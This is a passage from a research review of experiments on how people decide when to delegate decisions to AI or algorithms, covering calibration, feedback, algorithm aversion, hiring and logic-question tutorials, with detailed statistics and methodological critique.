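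People's feelings of certainty still gave some indication of whether they were right. In the group without the rule, people were right on 43% of the images they kept at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. We can estimate how much this helped the enforced-rule group by supposing that they would have got 71.7% right alone, as in the first experiment. Handing a random third of the images to the AI would have raised that to about 73.5%. Handing over exactly the images they were going to get wrong, a little over a quarter of the total, would have raised it to 89.9%. They reached 77.5%, roughly a quarter of the way from random delegation to perfect delegation.

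Two details suggest that participants were slightly reluctant to use the AI, although Fügener and colleagues conclude that they were not. People without the rule kept many images for which they rated their certainty at 1 or 2, even though they knew that the AI was right 77% of the time. People in the enforced-rule group also reported higher certainty on hard images than the others, about 3.2 compared with 2.8. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some of them may have overstated their certainty to avoid having the image handed to the AI. But a strong dislike of the AI seems unlikely, because delegation more than doubled after a few lines of advice.

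### Why the AI could delegate well to weak partners

The network's confidence scores averaged 0.769 and it classified 77 of the 100 images correctly, so its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average. Good delegation also requires discrimination, which means lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. The network's low scores must have fallen largely on images it got wrong, because otherwise the simulated team could not have beaten the AI alone by ten points out of a possible 13.

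This also explains why the partner didn't have to be good. Suppose the AI delegates 30 images, of which it would have got ten right. A partner who gets 15 of them right still adds five correct answers. In the simulation, three of the 146 pairings scored below the AI alone, and three-quarters scored 85% or more. Any threshold between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an average score above 84%, so it didn't need fine tuning.

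Part of the gain may have come from the network having a harder task than the participants. They chose among ten categories, while the network apparently chose among all 1,000 that it had learned. The right category was among its five best guesses for 94% of the images, so with the same ten options as the participants, it would probably have scored higher alone, and they would have had less to add.

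Fügener and colleagues also tested inversion on blurrier versions of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People alone scored 48.1%. The simulated team was still more accurate than either, beating the AI by nine percentage points at the best threshold. The researchers found that threshold by trying many on the same data, which somewhat inflates the nine-point gain, but every threshold below 0.95 gave an improvement.

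Newer kinds of AI may be worse at monitoring their own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models can do this to some extent but that substantial gaps remain.

### Feedback made no difference

People may delegate badly because they don't know which images they get wrong, so the 604-person experiment in the first draft tested whether telling them helps. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each of the first 50 images. On the next 50, they were no more accurate than the others, and those who could delegate did so about as often with feedback (20% of images) as without (19%).

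In a later experiment from February 2021, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after classifying each image, while a comparison group got no feedback. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without, and the delegation rates were 12.4% and 12.0%. This evidence is weaker because accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than in the earlier experiments on the same images, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work by online participants during the pandemic. At least half the people in each group delegated no more than one image in 100, so many of them may have ignored the option to delegate.

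The task may also have given people little to learn from. Finding out that they confused two breeds of dog does not help them much to judge whether they can recognise the object in the next photograph.

### Showing people how the AI reasons

In two later experiments, reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tried to improve people's knowledge of their own limits without giving them feedback. They showed people how an AI generally makes its predictions, reasoning that someone who sees the AI relying on things they had overlooked may start to doubt their own judgement.

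In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each had to predict the listing prices of four apartments from details such as living space and year of construction. They could delegate any apartment to a model that had learned from more than 8,000 listings. Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how each detail affected the model's predictions on average. One chart showed higher predictions for very old and very new buildings than for those from the 1960s. Nobody learned how accurate the model was or received feedback before the end.

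The agents were badly overconfident. Without the charts, they expected to get 54% of prices within 10% of the listing, but got 11%. Agents who saw the charts expected 44% and got 14%. The charts narrowed the gap from 43 points to 29, almost entirely by lowering expectations, since the small rise in accuracy could have been chance.

Agents who saw the charts delegated 54% of apartments instead of 41%, and they seem to have been better at choosing which ones to keep. Their average error on the apartments they kept fell from about €478,000 to €290,000. Delegating more apartments at random would have left that figure roughly unchanged.

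The charts probably reduced errors by helping the agents choose which apartments to keep, not by teaching them to price better. To check this, the experimenters made each agent decide whether to keep one apartment before seeing any details of it. Better pricing skill would have reduced errors on those apartments as well as the others, but the charts had no measurable effect there. The comparison rests on few cases, though, and average errors this large suggest that some wild estimates had a lot of influence.

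The average error across kept and delegated apartments fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Delegating every apartment would have cut it to €114,000. The AI was so much better than the agents that almost anything that made them doubt themselves would have helped.

The result also bears on whether a change in self-confidence alone changes what people do, which the chess study left open. The charts lowered the agents' confidence and led them to delegate more, without measurably changing their skill or their estimate of the AI's accuracy. But the charts also raised their trust in the AI, as measured by a questionnaire. Von Zahn and colleagues attribute about 23% of the extra delegation to better calibration and 31% to trust, so self-confidence was only part of the cause. Trust did not explain why the agents got better at choosing which apartments to keep rather than delegate.

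### A small gain in telling easy cases from hard ones

The estate agents gave only one estimate for the whole task, so their answers couldn't show any change in discrimination. In a second experiment, from April 2025, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid each of 30 loans and rated their confidence in each prediction. Von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people and kept 152 after excluding those who weren't paying attention.

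The charts again reduced overconfidence, from 11.8 to 4.2 points. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. To measure discrimination, the researchers used an earlier group's results to divide the loans into easy and hard ones.

| | Hard loans | Easy loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 46.2% | 80.5% | 34.3 points |
| Confidence without the charts | 67.5% | 69.8% | 2.3 points |
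| Confidence with the charts | 61.0% | 66.2% | 5.2 points |

The difference in confidence more than doubled, but it was still very small compared with the real difference in accuracy. People remained too confident on hard loans and became more underconfident on easy ones. The charts mostly lowered confidence on both kinds of loan.

Confidence fell mainly among people who felt that the AI's approach differed from their own, and barely changed among those who thought it was similar. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the groups were based on participants' own ratings after seeing the charts, and may have differed in other ways. If the mechanism is right, a model that has learned misleading patterns could make people doubt sound judgements, because its approach would also differ from theirs. Explanations don't always have this effect, and they failed to improve self-assessment in He and colleagues'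 experiment with logic questions.

### What delegation leaves out

All these participants had to choose between themselves and the AI before seeing its answer. A person who can see the AI's answer can compare it with their own. If the two match, both are more likely to be right. If they differ, the person can look again with a specific alternative in mind, and may recognise the right breed by name even if they would never have thought of it. People who are poor at predicting their own mistakes may therefore still spot them once they see another answer. But a plausible wrong answer from the AI can also lead someone to abandon a correct one.

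This may partly explain why Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants, who could see the AI's predictions, did so much better. But the categories in that study were also broader, and people probably have a better sense of whether they can recognise a bear than of whether they can name a breed of dog. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same images, giving some people a delegation button and others the AI's answer.

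## Who gains from AI at equal ability: an experiment on beliefs about one's own skill

If people who misjudge their own skill use AI badly, then of two equally skilled people, the one who judges their own skill more accurately should gain more from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 732 people in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. The study first appeared as an economics working paper, and *Management Science* published it in October 2025 as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, with the same main estimates.

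### Guessing who is over 21

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They saw 160 photographs of faces, one at a time, and used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were 16 to 19 years old and half were 23 to 26. Participants got no feedback between photographs.

The experimenters randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. The other 239 never saw one. The AI was a neural network, published in 2018, that guesses ages from faces, and the experimenters converted its output into a probability that the person was over 21. Counts in the online appendix by Caplin and colleagues imply that the AI was right on about 76% of photographs. People working alone averaged 65.5%, and the AI would have ranked in the top 6% of them. Participants learned only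 that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

The AI was well calibrated partly because of how the experimenters chose the photographs. They tested several hundred on 200 people, discarded those that almost everyone or almost no one judged correctly, and then picked 160 on which the AI's probabilities matched its accuracy. This selection also removed the easiest photographs, on which people would have had the best reason to trust themselves over the AI.

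To encourage honest answers, the experimenters picked one photograph at random for each person and based their chance of winning a $5 bonus on their answer for it. In the usual form of this rule, the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person in the photograph is over 21, 0 if not). Someone who is 70% sure and says so has a 79% chance of the bonus. If they say 100% instead, their chance falls to 70%. The experimenters gave participants few details of the formula and told them that honest reports would maximise their chances.

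### Separating skill from beliefs about skill

Each slider position gives both an answer and a level of confidence. A report of 80% means "over 21" with 80% confidence, and a report of 20% means "under 21" with 80% confidence. Caplin and colleagues defined a person's ability as the share of answers on the correct side of 50%. They measured miscalibration as the absolute difference between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone who is right on 65% of photographs with an average confidence of 80% is miscalibrated by 15 percentage points.

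The experimenters inferred participants' beliefs about their own skill from their average confidence, rather than asking directly. The measure therefore reflects overall confidence, not how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When participants worked alone, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and 79.5% of them were overconfident.

A simple comparison of well and badly calibrated people would be misleading because it would mix the harm of misjudging one's ability with the extra help that less accurate people can get from an AI. The calibration gap depends on both confidence and accuracy, so if two overconfident people are equally confident, the less accurate one is always worse calibrated.

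To separate the two, Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration on the 80 photographs that nobody saw with the AI, and then fitted this equation to accuracy on the other 80:

accuracy = α₀ + α₁ × ability + α₂ × calibration + AI × (β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × calibration)

AI is 1 for people who had its help and 0 for the rest, and ability and calibration are measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient β₀ is the gain from AI for a person who is average on both. The most important coefficient is β₂, the extra gain for someone whose calibration is one standard deviation better than that of an equally able person. Using separate photographs avoids the problem of reusing the same data, which critics found in the Dunning-Kruger studies, because lucky guesses on the first 80 can't also raise someone's score on the second set.

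### The gain for four kinds of people

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average. In the equation with both traits, the predicted gain was 6.16 points for a person of average ability and calibration. It was 2.16 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability and 1.35 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. The table gives the predicted gains for four hypothetical people, who are one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

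| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62% | 72% | 9.7 points |
| Low ability, badly calibrated | 62% | 69% | 7.0 points |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70% | 75% | 5.4 points |
| High ability, badly calibrated | 70% | 72% | 2.7 points |

At either level of ability, well-calibrated participants gained 2.7 points more from the AI than badly calibrated ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.8 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. Calibration made almost no difference to how well people did without the AI. With the AI, weak participants who were well calibrated did about as well as strong participants who were badly calibrated, although the strong participants scored eight points higher when working alone.

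None of the four does as well as the AI alone. Of the participants who had its help, 68% would have scored higher by copying all of its answers.

Eighty photographs may be too few to measure ability well. Someone whose true accuracy is 66% will often score five points higher or lower by luck. If confident people are more skilled than the test shows, they would gain less from the AI because of their skill, and the equation's estimate for calibration would wrongly include that difference. To check, Caplin and colleagues repeatedly split the 80 photographs into random halves and used each person's score on one half to correct for luck in the other. This raised the estimated effect of calibration from 1.35 to 1.84 points, though with a wider margin of error. The effect also remained when they used quite different measures of ability and calibration.

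### Better calibrated, or just less confident

An overconfident person's calibration gap is their confidence minus their accuracy, so if accuracy is fixed, the gap can shrink only if confidence falls. For the four-fifths of participants who were overconfident, "better calibrated at equal ability" therefore means "less confident at equal ability". The AI was better than nearly everyone, and less confident people probably listen to it more. So the main result could come from low confidence alone, whether or not that confidence was accurate.

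Results from underconfident people could show whether accurate beliefs are what help people gain from AI. If they are, an underconfident person should gain less than an equally able person with accurate beliefs. Caplin and colleagues compared overconfidence and underconfidence and found no significant difference in how much harm they did (p = 0.34), but so few participants were underconfident that the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

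They also analysed the photographs the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. For a participant of average ability and confidence, the AI's help raised accuracy by 13.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. More overconfident people benefited less when the AI was right, by 2.5 points per standard deviation of overconfidence, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also seemed to lose less accuracy when the AI was wrong, by 1.9 points per standard deviation, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that overconfident people tend to rely on AI too little, but only weak evidence that underconfident people tend to rely on it too much.

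People who worked alone were right on 70% of the photographs that the AI got right, but on only 53% of those it got wrong, which is barely above chance. The AI and the participants tended to make mistakes on the same faces, so people could gain little by overriding the AI, and underconfidence did little harm. An experiment with an AI that is worse than most of its users would be a better test, because low confidence should then do harm while accurate beliefs should still help.

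### The same pattern among radiologists

Guessing ages is very different from most professional work. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of Caplin's coauthors, looked for the same pattern in existing data on professional radiologists, who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions.

Among 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. At equal ability, each standard deviation of better calibration added 1.9 points to this gain (p = 0.043). The estimated effect of the AI was a gain of 5.1 points for a radiologist with low ability and good calibration, and a loss of 1.5 points for one with high ability and poor calibration.

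When Martin extended the analysis to 227 radiologists, the benefit of calibration shrank to about 0.5 points per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). With expected calibration error as the measure, the estimate was 0.36 points, and the true effect could be zero. Martin had not registered this analysis in advance, which left some freedom in how to do it. The effect is in the same direction as in the age-guessing experiment, but it is too small to make much practical difference to a hospital.

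The larger sample also shows why ability has to be held fixed. When Martin did not control for ability, calibration had almost no relation to the gain from AI.

### Removing miscalibration on paper

Caplin and colleagues used their equation to estimate how much misjudgement limits what an AI can do for weaker performers. They refitted it with ability and calibration in their original units and predicted each participant's accuracy with and without the AI. They measured inequality by the interquartile range, which is the gap in predicted accuracy between the person a quarter of the way from the bottom and the person a quarter of the way from the top.

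Next, they set everyone's calibration gap to zero, as if each person's average confidence equalled their accuracy. They recalculated the predictions without changing ability or the coefficients.

| Interquartile range of predicted accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration for everyone | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

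The AI alone narrows the gap by 34%, from 5.84 to 3.86 points. Adding perfect calibration narrows it by 61% in total, to 2.30 points. Caplin and colleagues attribute the extra reduction to the fact that low-ability participants, who could gain most from the AI, also tended to be the worst calibrated. Correcting everyone's beliefs would therefore help low-ability participants most.

The 61% figure comes from making people equally calibrated, however well or badly. The equation is linear and gives calibration the same effect at every level of ability, so a calibration gap shared by everyone would shift every prediction by the same amount and leave the differences between people unchanged. Giving all the participants the same bad gap of 20 points would therefore also reduce the range to 2.30.

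The working paper reports only the inequality figures for this simulation, but the equation implies that perfect calibration would raise average accuracy with the AI, since everyone's calibration would improve or stay the same. If the average participant was one to two standard deviations short of perfect calibration, which is a guess, the average gain from AI would rise from about 7 points to between 8 and 10, at 1.35 points per standard deviation. Average accuracy would then be about 74% or 75%, still slightly below what people would get by always following the AI.

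The percentages also describe predicted accuracy, which leaves out any variation in people's scores that ability and calibration don't explain. That variation would presumably remain after a correction, so inequality in actual scores would probably shrink by a smaller percentage. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), the publisher's press release, describes the 34% and 61% as reductions in the gap between "top and bottom performers", but the figures are for the middle half of the predictions and don't directly measure either extreme.

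### Nobody's beliefs changed

The calculation also assumes that calibration causes the extra gain. The experimenters could randomly assign the AI but not people's calibration, so well-calibrated people may differ from others in other ways that affect how much they gain. For example, a careless participant might push the slider to the ends of the scale and also pay little attention to the AI's estimate. Carelessness would make that person look overconfident and gain little from the AI, and lowering their confidence wouldn't fix it.

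Differences in reasoning ability or background are less likely explanations. Caplin and colleagues gave everyone a short test of abstract reasoning, and the effect of calibration hardly changed when they adjusted for the scores. It was also the same after they adjusted for age, gender and other background details, but neither check accounts for carelessness.

Even if calibration is the cause, the simulation assumes a perfect correction that changes nothing else. A real correction might overshoot and leave people underconfident, or it might reduce their trust in the AI as well as in themselves. Caplin and colleagues leave open whether, how and for whom calibration can be trained for work with AI. Martin is more hopeful in the INFORMS release, saying earlier research found that even short interventions improve calibration.

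But people who become better calibrated in a training exercise don't necessarily use an AI better afterwards. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learning to spot cancerous blood cells became better calibrated after seeing an AI's unadjusted probabilities, which understated its accuracy. They took the final test without the AI, so it didn't measure how well they would use one. Other experimenters have tried to change people's view of their own ability, by showing them their track record or giving them a tutorial, and then measured their decisions with an AI.

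## Forecasting and hiring: showing people their own record beside the algorithm's

The most direct way to correct people's view of their own accuracy is to show them their record. In the best-known experiments on this, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing its record beside their own, even when the algorithm had done better. In a later experiment on hiring, people became more willing to use an algorithm after learning their own score. The experiments showed people different information, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

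### Betting on a model after watching it make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In three of them, laboratory participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business-school students had done compared with their classmates, using eight details such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, Mechanical Turk workers estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. The researchers built the models from past data, using the same kinds of information that participants had.

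In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts in a practice round, make their own, do both, or skip the round. Those who did the practice round saw the true answer after each forecast. Everyone then chose, before seeing the new cases, whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In most of the studies they chose between the model and themselves, but in one they chose between the model and another participant. The choice covered ten new forecasts in the student task and one in the airline task.

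*Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the original data, gives the number of people in the larger airline study who chose the model. The table also shows how many of the 50 states participants thought they would rank exactly right, and how many they thought the model would.

| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Exact ranks expected from themselves | Exact ranks expected from the model |
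|---|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 145 of 267 (54%) | 16.7 | 30.4 |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 8.6 | 15.8 |

People who had seen the model's forecasts were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose it, even though its estimates missed the true rank by 4.3 places on average and participants' estimates missed by 8.3. The same drop appeared in all four studies in which the researchers varied what people saw. The model's lead was smaller in the student task, where people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's.

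Some of the people who saw both records will have seen themselves do better than the model, which would be a good reason to reject it. But across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both (83%) saw the model do better. In the larger airline study, the published statistics imply that 103 of the 230 people who saw the model do better chose it (45%), compared with 57% of those who had never seen its forecasts. Of the 25 who had matched or beaten the model, only three chose it. People therefore took some notice of who had done better, but those who saw the model outperform them were still less willing to use it than those who had never seen its forecasts. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies, but not in the smaller airline study (p = 0.11).

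### Whether the forecasters overrated themselves

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing their own forecasts did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves in any of the three studies that tested this. In the study where the alternative to the model was another participant, seeing that person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person. People may be more forgiving of their own mistakes than of anyone else's, but one study is weak evidence for this.

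Whether the forecasters were overconfident depends on what they were asked to estimate. When asked how many states they would get exactly right, people who had skipped the practice round expected 16.7, but the true figure was about 2.2. Seeing their own errors halved people's estimate, but it was still about four times too high.

Participants were much better at estimating their average error. Without any practice, they thought they would miss by 8.1 places, close to the true 8.3. They thought the model would miss by 5.1, but it missed by 4.3. After seeing both records, they put their own average error at 8.3 and the model's at 6.5. The practice round made their estimate of the model's error worse, while their estimate of their own stayed about right.

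Even then, participants on average thought the model was more accurate than they were, yet 58% bet on themselves. Overestimating their own accuracy can't explain much of that, at least for the group as a whole. Some people could have rated themselves too high and others too low without this showing in the averages. Participants also rated accuracy after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit the choice.

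Another explanation is that people will accept a worse average for a better chance of an excellent forecast. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that supports this. If this explanation is right, showing people that the algorithm has a better average may not persuade them to use it. But the airline results don't fit it well, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Even among those who believed this, only 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen its forecasts, and 55% if they had.

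Self-confidence did seem to matter in the one study where everyone saw both records. The researchers randomly varied how participants earned their bonus. Some earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within five percentiles or were paid according to their average error. Participants under the 20-percentile rule were more confident in their own forecasts, averaging 3.20 out of 5 compared with 2.67 under the stricter rules, and they chose the model less often. Confidence in the model hardly differed between the groups.

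The chess study could not separate self-confidence from skill. In this study, the payment rule changed people's confidence without making them better forecasters. This separates the two only partly, because the rule also changed what counted as a good forecast.

### Hiring managers who learned their score

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024) tested giving people feedback on their own record without showing them the algorithm's. The participants were US residents recruited online, and 754 of them acted as managers.

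Other participants, the workers, had taken a pattern-reasoning test and a counting test, followed by a "job task" that mixed the two. Each manager studied the full results of 20 workers and then made 20 hiring decisions. In each, the manager saw the gender and test scores of two workers and tried to pick the one who had done better on the job task. The experimenters paired workers with similar scores, which made the choice difficult. One decision, picked at random, earned the manager £2 if it was right.

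After estimating how many of their 20 decisions were right, managers chose whether to let an algorithm's decisions replace all of theirs. The algorithm was a simple formula based on the workers' gender and two test scores. It picked the better worker 66.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the managers, who didn't know either figure when they made their estimates.

Before choosing, one group learned their score out of 20 and whether they had overestimated it, underestimated it or been about right. Another group saw the algorithm's formula, and a third group got neither. Dargnies and colleagues also worked out which choice was better for each manager.

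| What managers learned before choosing | Handed the decisions to the algorithm | Made the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Their own score | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| The algorithm's formula | 32.2% | 36.3% |

Learning their score made managers considerably more willing to use the algorithm, and the extra delegation came mainly from those who stood to gain from it. About half of them still chose wrongly.

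Seeing the formula made no measurable difference. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that it may have looked too simple to be good, or that some managers couldn't follow it. The charts in von Zahn and colleagues' experiments did lead people to delegate more, and could show estate agents something they had overlooked. The hiring formula had only three inputs, all of which managers already knew about, so it gave them less reason to doubt themselves.

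### Most of the gain did not come from correcting overconfidence

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect of the feedback to overconfidence, but the managers in their study were only slightly overconfident. On average, they thought they had made 11.5 correct decisions out of 20, when they had made 11.2. Men estimated 11.7 and scored 11.0, while women's average estimate matched their average score of 11.3. An average error of 0.3 decisions seems too small to explain a 16-point rise in delegation.

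The researchers' statistical analysis supports this doubt. They estimate that feedback raised delegation by 13 points for managers who had guessed their score exactly right, and by another 3.4 points for each decision by which managers had overestimated their score. The average overestimate was 0.3 decisions, which adds only about one point.

Correcting beliefs probably mattered more for who delegated than for how many did. By the same estimates, feedback made managers who had overestimated their score by four decisions about 27 percentage points more likely to delegate, and had almost no effect on those who had underestimated it by four. This pattern is roughly the desirable one, because people who score lower than they expected usually have more to gain from the algorithm.

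It is less clear why feedback changed the minds of managers who had already guessed their own scores correctly. A confirmed score of 11 out of 20 may be more persuasive than a guess of 11 because the manager can no longer hope that the real score was higher. It also shows that the manager did hardly better than a coin toss. The experiment did not test these explanations.

The score was also unusually informative because it described the decisions at stake. A manager who scored 11 out of 20 knew that keeping those decisions gave a 55% chance of winning the £2. A single score on past cases is a less certain guide to new ones and can easily mislead. A manager who picks the better worker 56% of the time in the long run will score below 9 or above 13 out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

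### Why the two experiments point in opposite directions

The two experiments differ most clearly in whose record people saw. The hiring managers saw only their own, so the fairest comparison is with the forecasters who saw only their own. In the larger airline study, 60% of those forecasters chose the model, compared with 54% of those who saw neither record, a rise of about 6 points (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 14). The rise among hiring managers was 16 points (about 7 to 24). These intervals overlap, so the effect of seeing one's own record may have been similar in the two experiments.

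Forecasters became less willing to use the model only when they saw its mistakes, and the hiring managers never saw such mistakes. The forecasters' expectations changed in the same way. People with no practice expected the model to get 13.7 more states exactly right than they would. Those who had seen only their own errors expected a lead of 16.7, and those who had seen both records expected a lead of 7.2. Seeing both records lowered people's opinion of themselves, but it lowered their opinion of the model more.

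The hiring managers might therefore have delegated less if they had also seen the algorithm get a third of its decisions wrong, or more because they would have known it beat them by 11 points. Dargnies and colleagues' experiment can't show which would have happened.

The form of the feedback may also matter. Forecasters saw one error at a time and had to work out for themselves whether they or the model was ahead, which is hard after 10 or 15 cases. They could easily remember a single bad miss by the model better than its steady lead. Managers received a total, in which no individual mistake stands out. Fügener and colleagues gave people the right answer after each photograph and found no change in delegation, which fits this explanation. But neither the forecasting nor the hiring experiment compared single errors with totals, so it is only a plausible guess that totals work better.

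Neither experiment showed people both their own overall accuracy and the algorithm's, such as "you were right 56% of the time and the algorithm 67%". This would show people how the algorithm compares with them without drawing attention to its individual mistakes. Given these results, it seems more promising than either form of feedback the researchers tried.

Both experiments asked people to make an all-or-nothing choice between their own judgement and the algorithm's. This shared design doesn't explain why the results differ, but it limits how far they apply to ordinary work with AI. If one decision covers every case, people need to know only whether they or the algorithm is more accurate overall, which they can see by comparing two totals. Someone who sees the algorithm's advice on each case also needs to know which of their own answers to doubt. Displays that estimate the user's accuracy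 on each case, as in a later experiment on income prediction, are meant to provide this information.

People may also dislike giving up control of every case at once. Dargnies and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst's team in which people were much more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Some people who rejected the algorithm in the all-or-nothing experiments might therefore have taken its advice on individual cases.

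### Replications and longer experience

The airline result seems fairly reliable. Similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study to check the smaller one, and found the effect again. *Replication report resources*, a guide to planning replications, reports that Jung and Seiter repeated the larger study in 2021 and found an effect of similar size.

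Other research supports the idea that people turn against algorithms after seeing them err, rather than disliking them from the start. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared once they knew the advisers and had seen them make mistakes, but it disappeared when the adviser showed that it could learn. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* also found no general preference for human advice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites their experiment as further evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after it errs.

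People seem most reluctant to use an algorithm when it would replace their own judgement. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins contrasts the forecasting studies with six experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern in the student task, although they caution against comparing separate studies. People bet on the model more often against another participant than against themselves.

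Longer experience may help people learn from their own record and the algorithm's. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, a later working paper, people who gain such experience, with regular feedback, learn to judge the limits of their own abilities better and use the algorithm more often. The better forecaster can build a larger lead over 40 rounds than over the 10 or 15 practice rounds used by Dietvorst and colleagues.

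### How long a record needs to be

In the first student study, the model was clearly better on average, but only 61 of the 90 people who saw both records saw it outperform them. The results the other 29 saw gave them no reason to choose it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a longer record would help. Over 15 students, the model's average error was 3.5 percentiles smaller than the participant's, but this lead had a standard deviation of 6.1 across participants. If luck caused all of that variation, a record of 60 students would halve the standard deviation, and about 88% of participants would see the model ahead. Some of the variation must reflect real differences in skill, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

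An organisation could calculate an algorithm's accuracy from thousands of past cases, but a person's record has to come from cases they decided themselves. In many jobs, the outcomes of those cases take a long time to arrive. The measure of success in the student task included promotions and pay rises two years after graduation, so a real admissions officer would wait years to find out how accurate their first 60 forecasts were.

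## Logic questions: a tutorial for people who overestimate themselves

A score on a dozen cases is a noisy measure of ability, and it doesn't show people what they did wrong. A tutorial can teach people more with a few cases by explaining each mistake. He and colleagues wrote one for people who overestimate themselves on logic questions, hoping that these people would then take more of an AI's good advice.

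According to the abstract, the tutorial made people's self-assessments more accurate and helped overestimators rely on the AI appropriately, but it may have harmed people who had underestimated themselves. Half the participants did not get the tutorial, and comparing them with the other half gives little support to any of these claims.

### Sixteen questions and a scripted AI

The 249 participants came from Prolific. Each question gave a short argument and four options. In one, a physician notes that doctors in their country prescribe much less ulcer medicine than doctors in two similar countries, and concludes that people in their country must get fewer ulcers. Participants had to pick the option that would most strengthen this argument.

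Everyone answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then another batch of six. They answered each question alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. After each batch of six, they estimated how many they had got right with the advice. They earned £2.50, plus 10p for every right final answer.

The experimenters simulated the AI's recommendations, according to *Knowing Better Than the AI* (Kuiper, 2022), a master's thesis on the same experiment. In each batch of six questions, the simulated AI recommended the right answer on four and a randomly chosen wrong answer on the other two. A real model's mistakes would probably be more tempting than random ones, so bad advice may have been easier to reject here than in ordinary use.

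For half the participants, the four questions in the middle were the tutorial. After giving their final answer to each question, they learned whether it was right. If it was wrong, they also read a hand-written explanation of why the correct answer was better and why theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Half of each group also saw highlights in the text as an explanation of the AI's advice.

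Participants' first answers were right 41.4% of the time, and their final answers 56.9%. Copying every AI recommendation in the two main batches would have given 66.7% accuracy, so most people would have done better by following the AI more.

### Overestimators took less advice

He and colleagues compared each participant's estimate for the first batch with their actual score. The estimate was too high for 101 people, exactly right for 76 and too low for 72.

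The researchers assessed how well these groups used the advice with two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI was right, and RSR (relative positive self-reliance) is the share of right first answers that they kept when the AI was wrong.

Suppose someone's first answer is wrong on three questions where the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's answer on two of them. Their RAIR is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If their first answer is also right on one question where the AI is wrong, and they keep it, their RSR is 1. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

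| First batch | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

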